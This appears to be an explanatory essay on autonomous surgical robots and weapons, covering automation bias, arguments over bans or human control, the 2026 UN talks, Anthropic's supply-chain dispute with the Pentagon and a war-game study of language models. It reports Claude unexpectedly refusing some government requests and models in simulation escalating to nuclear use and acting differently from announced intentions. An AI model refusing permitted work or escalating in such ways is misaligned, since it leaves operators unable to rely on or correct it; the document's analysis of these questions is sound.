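The evidence for warnings and confidence scores is weaker. Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is, according to RSNA. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. A general warning doesn't help clinicians decide which suggestions to doubt. A confidence score for each image might, if it is low when the AI is wrong.

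### When people and machines do better together

In a 2018 study by David Steiner and colleagues, six pathologists looked for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. With an algorithm's help, they were more accurate than either the algorithm or the pathologists alone, and they found 91% of the smallest tumours, compared with 83% without it. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, in which two radiologists normally read each image. Using AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial didn't test the AI alone, but its results come from real screening and are good evidence against assuming that automation bias cancels out the benefit of a good machine.

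Surgical studies are promising but much smaller. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of autonomous assistants, includes a ten-person study in which the assistant reduced workload and task time fell by about 25%. Such studies mostly measure speed and effort when the assistant works correctly, rather than whether the surgeon notices a failure.

However, when Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024, they found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the supervisor calculation, since someone less accurate than the machine will often overrule it when it is right. A human supervisor is most useful when they have information the machine lacks, such as that a friendly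 aircraft is due to land.

### From the laboratory to the theatre and the battery

Machines in these experiments fail far more often than anyone would accept in surgery. Dratsch's supposed AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time. Some studies also make what people are looking for unusually common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas real screening finds it in well under 1 woman in 100. People who often encounter errors have reason to stay alert, so the experiments could underestimate how much a surgeon would rely on a robot that fails once in 1,000 stitches.

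Volunteers in an experiment may check less carefully than officers do, because misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft harms nobody and an officer's mistake may kill a pilot. But the officers who fired Patriots in 2003 and the operators of the Therac-25 also knew the stakes, and they had learned from training or experience to trust their machines.

The tasks also differ. A mammogram is a still image that the radiologist can look at again. The review of ultrasound reporting identified no experiment that gave sonographers deliberately wrong AI advice during a live scan, which would be closer to watching a robot sew moving tissue. Most participants worked alone, whereas surgeons and battery officers work in teams, where a colleague may notice an error or each person may assume that someone else is checking. The West Point cadets were future officers, not trained missile crews.

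Hospitals and armies should therefore not use the 50% from the example above, or Dratsch's 45.5%, in an assurance case as the rate at which their own staff will catch errors. They can measure that rate instead. Airport security already does something similar by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags and recording whether screeners notice. An air-defence unit could insert false tracks into its exercises, and a hospital could have surgeons supervise a simulated robot that occasionally misplaces a stitch. The planted errors would have to be rare enough that staff didn't expect them, so measuring the rate would take many hours, but staff would also get practice at catching errors.

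## What severity is held to justify: a ban, human control or a reliability standard

An army that measures how often its supervisors catch errors can estimate how many wrongful engagements they will miss. It still has to decide how many are acceptable, and whether a machine should be allowed to attack people at all. People who agree that these failures can be catastrophic disagree about what that severity justifies. Some want to prohibit certain uses however reliable the machine is. Others would allow its use if humans keep judgment and responsibility, or once it does less harm than the people it replaces.

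### Prohibition whatever the reliability

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the treaty would ban weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that directly target humans. In its 2021 position, the ICRC objected to "substituting human decisions about life and death with sensor, software and machine processes".

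An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile, such as a warm upright shape holding a long object. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activated the weapon may not know whom it will strike, when or where. On this view, nobody decided to kill the particular person who dies. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, calls this "digital dehumanisation" because it reduces a person to a set of data points. The coalition wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control.

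There is also the practical argument that a person's legal status, unlike a tank's, can change in a second. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been one. This is a strong reason to distrust today's machines, but it would not apply to a machine that recognised surrender better than soldiers do. Only the argument about who decides supports a ban regardless of how reliable the machines are.

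The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. This concern grows as the weapons become more reliable, because a drone that consistently finds a particular face is more useful to an assassin than one that often picks the wrong person.

### Human judgment and responsibility

The United States holds that an autonomous weapon can be lawful and acceptable if people exercise appropriate judgment over its use. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war", so compliance depends on whether the commander used the weapon properly, not on the weapon's ability to interpret the law.

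In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American diplomats made the best case against requiring human control at every moment. They argued that a machine should help carry out what its commander intends, and gave the example of a system on some fighter jets that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns it to the pilot. The requirement would forbid this system, even though a pilot who has passed out can't fly the aircraft and would want the system to take over.

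Most surgeons who write about autonomous robots seem to hold a similar view, including the King's College London group that wants human surgeons to remain the chief decision-makers. A surgeon knows things the robot's camera can't show, for example that a patient would rather live with a tumour than a stoma. The surgeon can also abandon the operation, and the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation.

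This view depends on the human being able to do the job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they could barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer with ten seconds to veto a shot is formally responsible for it, but if automation bias means that the officer catches only half of the machine's errors, much of the protection is lost.

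### Doing less harm than people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the New York Times in 2008 of his hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". His argument starts from how badly people behave in war. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported mistreating them.

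He argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. He adds that a robot wouldn't act out of revenge for a dead friend, can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can, and could record and report crimes by the humans around it.

Arkin also designed a guardrail, which he called an ethical governor. It is a runtime monitor that sits between the robot's planning software and its weapon:

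1. The planning software proposes an attack.
2. The governor checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack breaks any of them, it blocks the shot.
3. It then checks whether the mission's orders positively require an attack on this target. If they don't, it blocks the shot even though nothing prohibits it.
4. If the attack passes both checks, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the shot if even that harm would be excessive.

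Anger would not affect such a governor, but it can apply a rule against shooting people who surrender only if the perception software detects the surrender. Arkin proposed these robots for narrow missions, such as fighting snipers, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet the standard. He opposes a permanent ban because it would keep soldiers doing work that machines might one day do with fewer civilian deaths.

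Advocates of autonomous surgery make the same kind of argument about surgeons, whose skill varies. Axel Krieger, who helped develop the bowel-stitching robot STAR, said in 2022 that such robots could lead to "a democratized surgical approach to patient care", in which results depend less on who operates.

The stronger version concerns patients who have no surgeon. In 2015, the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that five billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery and anaesthesia, and that the world needed 143 million more operations a year. A surgeon takes over a decade to train and may then leave for a richer country, whereas a robot's software, once written, costs almost nothing to copy.

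To help patients who have no surgeon, a robot would have to operate without one, and nobody has tested such a robot on a patient. If it stopped partway through an operation, the patient would be left with an open incision and nobody there able to finish by hand. The clinic would also need an anaesthetist, sterile instruments, blood and reliable electricity, which are often missing where there are no surgeons.

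### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries, and one banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Campaigners want a similar protocol for autonomous weapons.

Support for negotiations grew during 2026. According to the women's peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 during a week of talks in March. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair says in a United Nations transcript. In the autumn, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged them to agree a mandate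 for a protocol at the convention's review conference in November.

The UN conference ended early on 21 November without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure also forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings that week.

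Instead, the member states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch called the outcome "pushing the can down the road". Both reactions are fair, because the states have agreed for the first time to produce a text, but the countries that blocked a binding one can do so again in 2028.

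Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This let them proceed without the objectors, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers could still stigmatise a weapon and shrink its market, but it would do little to protect civilians those powers attack.

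### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same disagreement reached American courts in 2026 through a software contract. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's language model Claude under a usage policy that restricted it. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

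Anthropic's position on weapons differs from the ICRC's. In a February 2026 statement, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. This is an argument for a reliability standard, with the supplier judging whether its product meets it.

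Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that same month that the department didn't want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. If both statements are sincere, the two sides were arguing about who may rule out such a use, not about a weapon that either wanted to field immediately.

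On 27 February, Hegseth directed the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
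|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which focuses on adversaries who might sabotage a system | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which has a broader definition of risk |
| First ruling | March: blocked the label for the time being | April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | August: the label was unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She saw no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

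The majority in Washington had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

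The Pentagon is concerned about guardrails that fail by stopping a machine when it should act. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the ruling, recounts that the Pentagon's evidence included occasions when Claude refused government requests, some about threat assessments and classified documents. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved these problems. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment, but the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates.

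The Pentagon's better argument for keeping Claude out of work unrelated to fully autonomous weapons is the risk of unexpected refusals. A commander cannot plan around a model that unexpectedly declines to summarise an intercepted message during an operation. Contract limits alone are a weaker reason, because a commander can buy another model for fully autonomous weapons if the contract rules them out. The Pentagon can reply, however, that a company willing to train some restrictions into a model might add others later.

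Neither court decided whether a language model can safely select targets. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, arguing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

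### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

War games provide some evidence on how such models handle decisions about force. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and notified only the side that had made the move.

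At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how GPT-5.2 played. In open-ended games it rarely used nuclear weapons, and it lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario had a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another. That is plausible, but if deadlines made no difference, the six wins would still be split this unevenly between the two kinds of game about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

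The rules probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, and doing so caused it no real-world harm. The models also received leader profiles that described one side as a dramatic risk-taker, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne didn't test human players under the same rules, so the result in 20 of 21 games can't establish that models are more aggressive than people.

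Even the worst outcomes are hard to interpret, because Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to the accident rule but writes in some footnotes that the model chose them. No war game can show how a model would behave when connected to real weapons and working with officers, allies and bad data, and this one didn't test whether a model can tell a tractor from a tank. Payne also points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games are best seen as a reason to test a military model under time pressure before relying on its restraint.

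### Whether people are the right comparison

The argument for letting a machine act once it does less harm than people depends on which people it is compared with and what would happen without it. Suppose that of 1,000 patients with a blocked bowel, 20 die if a surgeon operates, 50 if a robot operates alone, and 500 if nobody operates. Using the robot would then cause 30 more deaths per 1,000 patients in a city hospital where a surgeon could operate, but prevent 450 in a district with no surgeon.

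But the alternative to the robot in that district may be a medical assistant trained to operate. Mozambique has trained such assistants since the 1980s, and in 2002 they did 92% of the major obstetric operations in its district hospitals, as Caetano Pereira and colleagues reported in 2007. A da Vinci surgical robot costs roughly $2 million. A health ministry with that much money should compare the operations it would get from the robot with those it would get by training and paying more assistants.

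Arkin compares a robot with an unaided soldier, but his governor could also be fitted to a soldier's weapon. The soldier would still decide when to fire, and the governor could only block unlawful shots. If this combination killed fewer civilians than either an unaided soldier or an autonomous robot, it would be better by Arkin's standard. A governor would be much harder to fit to a rifle than to a drone, but many modern weapons already have a computer between the trigger and the warhead.

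The comparison also usually assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and two are wrongful. A machine that erred half as often would carry out one wrongful attack in 100. But if the army carried out 300 attacks because it no longer risked its own troops, there would be three wrongful attacks instead of two. A robot that made surgery cheaper wouldn't raise the same objection, because more surgery usually means more people getting help they want.

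A patient can decide whether to accept a slightly riskier operation by a robot tomorrow instead of waiting until next year for a surgeon. A person attacked by an autonomous weapon has no say in whether it is used. The claim that a human soldier would have been more likely to kill them by mistake matters to them only if a human soldier would otherwise have attacked.

### Dignity and accountability

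Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death. On this view, even a machine that makes no mistakes wrongs the people it kills, because nobody who understands what death means has considered whether to spare them.

The obvious reply is that war already kills people without anyone considering them. A gunner who fires over a hill never sees the people the shell hits, and it is hard to see how killing them this way respects their dignity more than killing them with a drone. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner's commander at least chose that place at that moment, while the commander of a searching drone chose only an area and a length of time. That difference is real but one of degree, since firing a shell at a whole village involves less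 consideration of the victims than using a drone that waits for one armed man.

The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is also hard to justify by dignity. The tank drone targets an object, but the tank has a crew of three or four, and no human decides that those particular people should die. If their deaths are acceptable, dignity can't require a human decision about every death. The distinction makes more sense as protection against mistakes, since a tank is easier to identify than a combatant, who can be confused with an armed civilian. It could also be justified because inspectors and courts can apply a simple prohibition more easily than a required error rate.

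Accountability is a separate problem. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when a truly autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, nobody can fairly be blamed, because the programmers didn't intend it, the commander couldn't predict it, and punishing a machine is pointless. The United States holds the commander responsible for deciding to use the weapon. This works if the commander was reckless, but much less well if the commander followed the rules and the drone hit a farmer in the one case in 10,000 that the approved error rate allowed.

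However, honest human mistakes also leave no one criminally responsible. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 had followed its procedures, and investigators did not blame any individual for a crime. A state can always promise a bereaved family an explanation and compensation without finding anyone guilty. Recorded data could even make a machine's mistake easier to explain than a soldier's, if the army releases the data.

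The dignity argument for an absolute ban has little force against surgical robots, but the argument for clear liability applies in full. Like an autonomous weapon, a surgical robot treats a person as data, but the patient agreed to this and the robot is used for their benefit. Doctors may operate on an unconscious accident victim without consent because they can presume that the victim would want to live, whereas nobody can presume that a person wants to be attacked. Accountability matters in both settings, but it is easier to secure in surgery because most injured patients know which hospital to sue, and a manufacturer could agree to pay for any robot error regardless of fault.

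### What delay costs

Both sides of the weapons debate say that delay leads to deaths, but they mean different delays. Arkin and the Pentagon worry about delaying machines that could protect soldiers or spare civilians. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said after the November conference that postponing a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Both claims can be true, since some weapons may save lives while others spread to people who will misuse them.

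In surgery, the cost of delay depends heavily on what patients have in the meantime. Suppose a new robot has an 80% chance of being good, with 10 deaths per 1,000 bowel operations, and a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw that raises this to 60. On average, it would cause

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 deaths per 1,000 operations

In the earlier example, a surgeon also loses 20 patients per 1,000, so where surgeons are available, waiting a year for a trial causes no extra deaths on average. A trial with 1,000 robotic operations would almost certainly reveal whether the robot was the good one or the flawed one. If it was the good one, hospitals could then save 10 lives per 1,000 operations without having risked adopting the flawed one. Where there is no surgeon and 500 in 1,000 patients die, even the flawed robot would save 440 of them, so each year of waiting would lead to at least 440 avoidable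 deaths per 1,000 patients.

This suggests running early trials where access is worst, but companies have used such trials to test treatments on poor people who had no real alternative, then sold the treatments mainly in rich countries. A patient who will die without the robot can consent to it, but not very freely. Fairness would require at least a commitment to leave a working service behind and a surgeon on site during the trial, who would also give patients a proper fallback.

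Hasty approval of a weapon often endangers people who don't benefit from having it sooner. Soldiers at a base under drone attack benefit from faster approval of an interceptor and share the risk that it is faulty. They are a little like a patient who accepts an experimental operation, except that they can't refuse orders. A farmer in the square that the tank drone searches bears the risk without getting the protection. Delay may also harm the farmer if the army shells the same fields instead, but an army that makes this argument should have to show that it would otherwise have used artillery.
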